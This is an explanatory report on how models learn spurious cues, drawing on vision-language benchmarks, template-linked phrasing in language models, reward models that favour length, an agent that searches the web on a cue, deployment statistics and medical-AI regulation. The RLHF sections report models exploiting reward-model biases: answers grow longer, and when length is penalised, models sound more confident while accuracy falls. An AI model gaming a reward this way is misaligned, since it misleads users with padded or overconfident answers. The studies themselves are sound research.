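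Benchmark developers often check whether questions can be answered without the picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this instruction than when they left the picture out without comment. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if a picture were there. The instruction might also have made it reason less carefully, and they acknowledge that they did not identify the cause. In either case, this check underestimates how many questions a model can answer from the text.

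Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of the three benchmarks, but much of the reduction is due to lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Like SpuriVerse, the remaining set consists of questions that models have already got wrong, and some may have wording that points to a wrong answer. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using these scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

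### What happens when the picture is there

None of these experiments shows that a model ignores a picture it has received. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim this, and GPT-5.1 scored 18 to 28 points higher when it received the pictures. A model might use the picture whenever there is one and rely on the text only when the picture is missing, or it might answer from the text in both cases and describe the picture to match. Its explanation can't show which of these happened, because the explanations for missing pictures looked just like those for real ones.

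Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture, as Goyal and colleagues did with their pairs and Vo and colleagues with their extra legs. Vo and colleagues showed that a model can receive a picture and still give the answer that the subject alone suggests. But they chose subjects for which that answer is exceptionally well known, so the result may not carry over to a chest X-ray, where the question leaves more than one answer plausible. A comparable medical test would pair the same question and patient history with X-rays that show different diseases.

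Asadi and colleagues propose a similar check for models in use, with software comparing each answer to the one the model gives without the picture. They report that a system of heart-diagnosis models with such checks no longer invented pictures, although its component models still did. A matching answer does not prove that the model ignored the picture, because the text and the picture often support the same diagnosis. If the software rejected every match, it would discard many correct answers, mostly for patients who have the disease that their history suggests.

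## Language models and agents that follow surface features of a request

The wording of a request can mislead a model even when the input contains no image. Developers usually build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text from the web, fine-tuning it on example requests with good answers, and then adjusting it using feedback on its own answers. The example requests and feedback are much less varied than the web, so they can easily contain new spurious cues.

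### Grammatical patterns tied to a subject

Many example requests come from templates, so requests on one subject can share a sentence structure. If many geography questions in the training data have the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" and few other questions do, a model could learn to respond to that sequence with the name of a country. The cue here is the sentence structure rather than a particular word, such as "nobody" or "never" in inference data.

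Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of word types as "Where is Paris located?" The model may have relied on that sequence, or the word "Paris" may have been enough to suggest France. To separate these explanations, they planted a correlation in 21,606 training examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The sentences all said roughly that one thing is associated with another, so that no word such as "located" would reveal the type of fact.

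They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on these sentences and tested it on five versions of each prompt. They also tested each fact in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. These mismatched prompts are the bias-conflicting examples. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Version of the prompt | Keeps the pattern | Keeps the meaning | Accuracy, matching pattern | Accuracy, mismatched pattern |
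|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | yes | yes | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | yes | yes | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | yes | no | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | yes | no | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | no | yes | 84% | 50% |

With the exact wording, a mismatched pattern lowered accuracy by 54 points. The drop was 51 points for the one-billion-parameter version and 41 points for the seven-billion-parameter version. When the pattern matched, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the model made little use of what those words meant. But random words lowered accuracy to 13% even though they also kept the pattern, so the model needed more than the sequence of word types. The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of this experiment.

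The neutral wording also makes the drop hard to interpret. A sentence saying that Paris has an established relationship with something does not specify whether the model should name a country, a continent or a river. In training, the pattern was the main clue to which answer was wanted, so a model that used it was not ignoring a clearer instruction. The experiment shows that a model can learn to link a pattern with a subject, but it does not measure how often that link would make the model misread a clear question.

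Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in FlanV2, an existing collection of instructions built by combining datasets with fixed templates. They used three of its tasks: tweet sentiment classification, a version of the SNLI inference task, and news summarisation. The table gives accuracy on the first two for prompts reworded with synonyms.

| Model | Tweets, familiar template | Tweets, unfamiliar template | Inference, familiar template | Inference, unfamiliar template |
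|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These drops are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. Any model sensitive to wording would do better on synonyms of the "familiar" prompts, whether or not it had linked a template to a subject. GPT-4o-mini's tweet scores with familiar templates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they come from very few prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They also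 report that links between grammar and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### How a reward model learns to favour long answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $R$, to predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

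$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}}$$

Finally, they train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

Preference data record which answer won but not why. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. If so, the reward model can predict some of their choices from length alone. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well length predicts the preferred answer in three collections of paired answers. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

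| Collection | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Suppose a reward model's only input is which answer is longer, and it gives that answer a fixed bonus. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons, so under the formula the best-fitting bonus is $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$. Training therefore rewards length even though length barely predicts which answer people prefer.

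This imbalance does not explain why the correlation is as high as 0.72, and WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but the highest correlation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair and found a likely reason. The models learned little from most pairs. The longer answer won in most of the pairs they predicted confidently and correctly, while most of their confident mistakes were on bias-conflicting pairs, in which the shorter answer won. As on Coloured MNIST, the models relied on the easy feature because the intended one was hard to learn.

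The language model trained with these scores wrote longer answers. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF, and in 64% on RLCD, compared with 63%. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

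Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length had mixed results. It removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight or nine points. Some loss is expected if the test pairs still favour longer answers, just as group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

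### When a longer answer is better

The length of an answer can affect its quality, unlike the forest behind a bird, which has no bearing on the bird's species. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A reward model that ignored length could therefore misjudge what people want. To show that a reward model relies too much on length, a test has to keep the quality of the answer fixed.

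*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answer length affected reward models' choices on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding the correct answer should not change how often a reward model chooses it over the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

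A model that overcorrects for length in mathematics can still favour longer answers elsewhere. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalised padding in the mathematics test, but its scores still correlated with length (0.27) on RewardBench2, a broader set of requests. Part of that correlation may arise because longer answers to those requests are better.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test of 1,000 bias-conflicting pairs from a public collection of people's votes between two chatbots' answers. In every pair, the losing answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, such as headings and lists. Five reward models agreed with the voters on between 20% and 51% of the pairs, averaging 32.8%.

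A perfect reward model would not score 100% on this test, because some of the votes are mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of all pairs and voters choose the worse answer a quarter of the time. The shorter answer would then be better in only 56% of the pairs it won, so a perfect model would score about 56%. The average score of 32.8% is still low by comparison, and four of the five models did clearly worse than guessing.

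To correct a reward model, Liu and colleagues changed only the weights $w$ of its last layer. They estimated a direction $C$ in the network's internal features that goes with an attribute such as length, and subtracted part of the weights along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer changes when the features move along $C$. Combining corrections for several attributes raised average accuracy on the conflicting pairs to 50.8%, compared with 37.6% for further training on altered pairs. However, a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the gain could come from either a good correction or an excessive one.

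The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the original and corrected versions of one of the reward models. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original version, but to only 285 with the corrected one. A separate language model rated the answers slightly higher after training with the corrected version (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). Llama-3.2-3B also wrote shorter answers after training with the corrected reward model, with no change in quality.

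Penalising length directly can do more harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward that subtracted points for every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged.

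Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as one cue replacing another. Reward models tend to favour confident answers as well as long ones, so once length no longer raised the reward, the language model gained more from sounding certain. This resembles the risk with UrbanCars, where correcting for the background could make a network rely more on the object. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt. Under either explanation, a developer who checked only the length would have judged the correction a success.

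### An agent that searches the web to solve a mathematics problem

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, before it answers. A cue can therefore affect its actions as well as its answer. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who built SpuriVerse, tested whether an agent would learn to choose a tool based on a cue in the request.

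They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could use web search, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which helps with the mathematics. It made eight attempts at each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever tools it used. Training lasted 30 steps.

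The researchers added a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. They tried three cues in separate training runs: a line that looked like a record number from a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of these cues indicates whether a question requires a search. After training, they tested the agent on new mathematics problems with and without the cue. The problems with the cue are the bias-conflicting examples, which were absent from training.

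DeepMath is the source of the training problems, and GSM8K is a collection of easier school problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | Test problems | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Web index line | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
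| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 48.8% |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |

The cues raised the search rate by 8 to 39 percentage points. They had almost no effect before training, and after training without cues they raised the rate by less than two points. The correlation in the training data must therefore have caused most of the increase.

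With the web index line, the search rate on GSM8K rose to 40%, but accuracy hardly fell. The agent can ignore useless search results and still solve the problem, so checking only the final answer would not reveal the failure. The answer markers lowered accuracy much more, but part of that drop may come from the instruction itself. An agent trained without a cue was also about five points less accurate on DeepMath when the prompt contained the instruction, though not on GSM8K.

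### Why only some cues worked

In the opposite experiment, Yang and colleagues added cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics problems. After this training, the agent did not run much more code on factual questions than it did after training without cues. The researchers suggest that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

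They then swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. The meaning of the cue therefore matters. The agent already associated "web index" with searching before this training, and the training seems to have strengthened that association.

The explanation based on skill is plausible but not well tested. The two tasks differ in many ways besides how much the agent improved, and each result comes from a single training run of one model. A better test would keep training the agent until it improved at mathematics, then check whether the programming cues began to work.

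The effect of the answer markers also depended on how strongly they were correlated with factual questions in training. When 80% of the training examples containing the markers were factual questions, the markers still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% they had no effect. At 60% and 50%, the increases were 1.4 and 2.1 points, about as large as after training without cues. On Coloured MNIST, accuracy changed gradually with the share of aligned images, so the sudden drop between 80% and 70% here may be partly due to chance variation in single runs.

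### Rewarding the choice of tool

The original reward does not penalize unnecessary searches. Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. A correct answer with one unnecessary search then receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

With this reward, search rates on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy with the cue rose in every case. The developer does not need to know the cue, because the judge considers only whether the question needs the tool. But the low search rates could also come from an agent that had stopped searching altogether, and the paper does not report how this agent performed on factual questions. The judge's instructions add to this concern because they count a tool as necessary only if a competent model could not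 answer without it. The judge might therefore penalise a search that a small model needs but a larger one does not.

### Cues that researchers planted and cues in ordinary data

The experiments differ in what the cue predicts, so their bias-conflicting examples also differ.

| Experiment | Cue | What the cue predicts | Bias-conflicting example | Origin of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | Grammatical pattern | Type of fact | A country fact in the pattern for genres | Planted |
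| FlanV2 | Template | Task | A tweet to classify in another task's template | Existing dataset |
| Preference data | Greater length | Which answer people prefer | A pair in which the shorter answer is better | Existing choices and votes |
| Tool use | Line or tag in the request | Which tool helps | A mathematics problem with a search cue | Planted |

Planting a cue makes it much easier to show what caused a failure. Yang and colleagues could train the same agent with and without the cue, then add the cue to the same problem. Shaib and colleagues had to guess from the model's answers which FlanV2 templates were familiar to it. However, a planted cue shows only that a model can learn such a rule, not how often real training data contain a similar cue or whether the correlation is strong enough to matter.

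Length is the best-documented of these cues in ordinary data, and it shows why a threshold from an experiment with planted cues may not apply elsewhere. The planted answer markers had little effect when 70% or less of the examples containing them were factual questions. In the preference data, the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but a correlation below 80% would not be a safe reason for a developer to dismiss a cue in preference data.

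## Deciding whether a model is reliable enough to deploy

A developer who knows or suspects that a model relies on a spurious cue still has to decide whether the model is good enough to use. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to decide this, because accuracy depends on how often the cue is misleading, which can differ between the test set and deployment.

Suppose model A classifies 98% of bias-aligned examples correctly and 60% of bias-conflicting ones. If a share $c$ of all cases is bias-conflicting, its accuracy is

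$$0.98(1-c) + 0.60c = 0.98 - 0.38c$$

Model B relies less on the cue and gets 94% of the aligned examples and 85% of the conflicting ones right.

| Share of cases that are bias-conflicting | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 89.5% |

A developer whose internal test set has 5% bias-conflicting cases would choose model A. But model A is the worse choice wherever more than about 14% of cases are bias-conflicting, and the developer can't tell from the test set what that share is elsewhere.

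Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. Among 1,000 cases, model A makes 19 mistakes on the 950 aligned cases and 20 on the 50 conflicting ones, so its accuracy is 96.1% overall but only 60% on the conflicting cases. The second figure can't be calculated from the first, because a model that got every aligned case right would reach the same average with only 22% accuracy on the conflicting cases.

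All these figures assume that only the mix of cases changes. At new camera-trap sites, error roughly doubled even on images cropped to the animal, so a model may also become less accurate within each group.

Measuring accuracy on the conflicting cases separately removes the dependence on the mix, but there may be too few of them. A random sample of 1,000 cases with 5% conflicts contains about 50. If the model gets 30 of those right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases is

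$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} = 0.60 \pm 0.14$$

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and 46% is worse than a coin toss if there are two possible answers. The average over all 1,000 cases has a margin of error of only 1.2 points. To reduce the margin for the conflicting cases to five points, the developer would need about 370 of them, which would take about 7,400 cases chosen at random. Even a perfect score on 50 conflicting cases would be inconclusive, since a model that is wrong on 6% of such cases would get all 50 right in about one test out of 22.

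### Models with equal scores that behave differently

A careful estimate for one trained model may not hold for the next one, even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. A number called the random seed controls random choices in training, such as the starting values of some weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The researchers checked whether such models differ by using stress tests, a term that covers accuracy by group, tests on data from a changed source and counterfactual tests.

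One of their experiments used a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on the same images from the United States and India and changed only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The ten AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. A smaller test set makes scores vary more anyway, so the researchers allowed for its size. If the copies really varied equally on both sets, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies were also almost equally well calibrated for each familiar camera but differed markedly for the new one. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease.)

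D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy was 75.9% on normal test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points on the pixelated images. Accuracy on normal images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the altered ones, so ordinary validation could not have identified them.

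Copies can also differ in how much they use a known cue. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. A model that ignores gender should rate both pairs alike, but the models tended to rate a profession as closer to "a woman" if more women work in it. The correlation between this difference in ratings and American employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 versions, while their scores on the ordinary test were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

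D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Ink beside a mole may reflect something the doctor knew that isn't visible in the photograph. If so, the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, and training another copy would not help. By contrast, the digits in Coloured MNIST are easy to read without their colours, so a model that ignored colour could score almost as well as one that used it. In such cases, a developer could train several copies and keep the one that does best on stress tests. That copy would then need a fresh test, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

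A developer may be able to make a model avoid the wrong cues without losing ordinary accuracy. McCoy and colleagues did this with BERT by adding training examples that contradicted the word-overlap rules, but group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Auditing the data before training

Stress tests need a trained model and someone who knows what to vary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed a tool that looks for possible cues in a medical dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The tool is called G-AUDIT, short for Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing. An attribute is anything recorded about an example, such as the clinic or the patient's sex. Its utility is how much information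 it gives about the label, and its detectability is how well a model can recognise it from the input.

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, defined both measures in earlier work at the same two institutions. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H$ is the entropy from the definition of a biased dataset, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. For example, suppose that 20% of the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and that a ruler appears beside half of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones. The uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.72 bits before we know whether a ruler is present and 0.62 bits after. The ruler's utility is the difference, 0.10 bits, or about 15% of the original uncertainty.

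To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They don't simply use the network's accuracy, because a network could predict a ruler by recognising cancer and guessing that a ruler is likely. They instead calculate how much information the prediction $\hat{A}$ gives about the attribute when the diagnosis is already known:

$$CMI(\hat{A};A \mid Y) = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y)$$

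Pavlak and colleagues assigned an invented attribute to skin images, more often to those of malignant lesions, without changing any pixels. Networks still predicted the attribute much better than chance, so an audit based on accuracy would have reported a visible cue. The conditional measure correctly detected none.

They then checked whether the measures predict harm. They added artefacts such as noise and JPEG compression to images from HAM10000, a public collection of skin photographs, and varied how strongly each artefact correlated with malignancy. In the worst-case test images, every benign lesion had the artefact and no malignant one did. Networks that had learned the correlation lost more accuracy when the artefact's utility was higher, and among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally reduced accuracy more. The audit detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations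 of artefact and correlation. It missed only very light compression, which had almost no effect on the networks.

In the unaltered HAM10000 images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink. G-AUDIT gave similar results on skin images, where image height, image width and year of collection had the highest risk of causing bias, according to the Jerusalem Post. These attributes presumably matter because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. This fits the suspicion of Bissoto and colleagues that skin classifiers use differences in equipment that people cannot see. In health records that researchers use to study stigmatising language, G-AUDIT found that the doctor's specialty was a greater risk for several tasks than the patient's sex or race, which a fairness review would normally check.

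A high ranking shows that a trained model could use the attribute, not that it will. The audit also can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded, such as the chest drains in the NIH data. Pavlak and colleagues assess each attribute separately, so several weak cues that together predict the diagnosis well could all rank low. The detectability score also depends on the network that makes the prediction. Theirs was fairly small, and a larger one might recognise attributes that it missed.

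Someone must also decide which attributes a model may use. *Data AUDIT* leaves age, sex and the lesion's position on the body out of its ranking because these matter clinically, whereas *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* treats age as a possible shortcut in chest X-rays. In the NIH data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average three years older than those without. When researchers selectively removed patients to widen this gap to 11 years, networks trained on the remaining images encoded age more strongly.

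### What other checks can miss

An audit before training leaves open how the finished model will behave, so developers also need tests of the model itself.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | A recorded attribute predicts the label and a network can detect it | Unrecorded cues, and whether a trained model uses any of them |
| External test | Accuracy falls on data from a new source | Cues that also work at the new source, such as chest drains |
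| Subgroup report | Accuracy differs between known groups | Groups that nobody labelled, and the cause of a difference |
| Counterfactual test | Changing the cue changes the prediction | Other cues, and how often this one misleads in practice |
| Monitoring after release | Accuracy or inputs change during use | Errors that nobody discovers, and changes in rare groups |

*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* gives an example of reporting results by subgroup. Glocker and colleagues set each chest X-ray model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. For each group of patients, they then subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of true cases that the model found. For fluid around the lungs, this difference was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For X-rays with no abnormal finding, it was about 7% lower for women.

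Such a report can show a hospital that there is a problem without showing the cause. The models might use a cue that works less well for one group, the labels might be less reliable for that group, or a single threshold might work poorly for that group.

Monitoring can reveal problems that no one anticipated, but it is slow to detect changes in a small group. Suppose the share of conflicting cases at a clinic that uses model A rises from 5% to 10%. Mistakes on these cases double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 patients, but average accuracy falls only from 96.1% to 94.2%. If the clinic confirms 200 diagnoses a month, its monthly accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so one month's results would probably not reveal the change.

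Monitoring also requires someone to learn the right answer. If doctors remove every mole that a model flags and send it to a laboratory, they soon find out about false alarms. A melanoma that the model classified as benign may be discovered only when the patient returns with advanced cancer, perhaps at another hospital. The recorded accuracy would then be too high because it would not count some of the most harmful errors.

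Independent evaluations of products in use are rarer than tests of research models. Winkler and colleagues conducted two such evaluations, testing classifiers already on the market. They did not need access to the training data, which manufacturers often keep private.

Tests of whether products help patients are rarer still. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis by MIT Critical Data, a group that shares hospital data for research. Of 1,357 AI-based devices that the FDA had authorised, only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. The other 1,354 may still be accurate, and some may have been tested at new hospitals. But a detector that recognises treated collapsed lungs by their drains could be very accurate and help no one, and a trial that measured patients' health could expose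 this. Even then, the trial would report averages, which could hide harm to a few patients if most benefited.

### Whether using a cue is always a fault

The disagreement about age is part of a wider one about context. A dermatologist considers a patient's age and the position of a mole, and most people would want a model to do the same. Ignoring a stable correlation reduces accuracy. In the example with 5% conflicts, model A makes 39 mistakes per 1,000 cases and model B makes about 65. If a clinic's patients and equipment never changed, choosing model B for its lower reliance on the cue would mean misdiagnosing about 25 more people per 1,000.

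Critics of this argument point to the people affected by the model's errors when the correlation no longer holds. In The Jerusalem Post's article, Mathias Unberath, a co-author of *Data AUDIT*, discusses a model trained on images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed rulers beside tumours. If someone later used the model with a smartphone, there would be no ruler, and the type of camera would be no guide to the disease. Unberath says the developer would have "just created health disparity". Presumably, people who can't easily see a specialist are the most likely to depend on a smartphone.

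The critics' concern applies even when the proportion of conflicting cases stays the same. Of 1,000 cases, 50 are conflicting, and model A misclassifies 40% of these while model B misclassifies 15%. Choosing B over A prevents 12.5 mistakes on the conflicting cases but adds 38 on the 950 aligned ones. Model A is therefore better only if a mistake on a conflicting case is less than about three times as harmful as one on an aligned case. For untreated collapsed lungs, the ratio could easily be higher.

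Whether a correlation will hold after deployment depends largely on why it exists. Older people get more cancer for biological reasons, so age should remain informative at another hospital, though its weight may differ. Ink marks depend on staff habits, which could change at any time. Deploying a model can also break such a correlation. D'Amour and colleagues point out that doctors would consult a skin classifier to help make the judgement that the ink records, so they would not yet have marked the mole. Ink could therefore be a reliable cue in archived photographs from every hospital and still be absent when the model is used.

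Even a stable cue can mislead the person using the prediction. If a model's score mostly reflects something a doctor already knows, such as the patient's age or the pathologist's grade, a doctor who treats the score as independent evidence counts the same fact twice.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA's broadest guidance on AI-based medical devices was still a draft in July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the whole life of such a device, and an appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. The draft contains only non-binding recommendations, so it imposes no duty to test for spurious cues or to report accuracy by group. It is marked "Not for implementation" and does not officially represent the agency's current thinking until it becomes final. An FDA agenda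 places the final version on its B-list, which is for lower-priority guidance.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to a model in advance. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently with a new camera. This suggests that the plan should require the manufacturer to repeat the stress tests after retraining a model, even if its ordinary test score hasn't changed.

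The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). Developers must also look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them (activeMind.legal). This duty would seem to cover a cue that makes a model miss collapsed lungs, even if the cue has nothing to do with race or sex, because it affects health.

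But representative data will not remove such a cue. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain when they are X-rayed, a representative dataset will contain the same proportion. So the duty to look for biases matters more here than the duty to collect representative data.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets no numerical threshold and does not mention worst-group accuracy. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance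 for specific groups of people. The manufacturer of model A could not declare only the overall accuracy of 96.1% if it knew that the model was right on just 60% of conflicting cases. A manufacturer that had never checked accuracy on conflicting cases might have less to disclose, although Article 10 is meant to make manufacturers check.

Testing for these failures can require sensitive data. To measure accuracy by ethnicity, for instance, a developer has to know the ethnicity of the people in the test set, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, broadened the legal basis for using it to detect and correct bias, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

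The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of them would have applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
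| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would generally apply to X-ray, skin and pathology models sold as medical devices. The listed areas do not include wildlife monitoring or online comment moderation, so these requirements would not normally apply to camera-trap classifiers or toxicity detectors. The rules for medical devices could still change before 2028. White & Case note that the European Commission can limit how far the Act applies where other EU laws already have equivalent requirements for AI, and that many of the technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements are still being developed.
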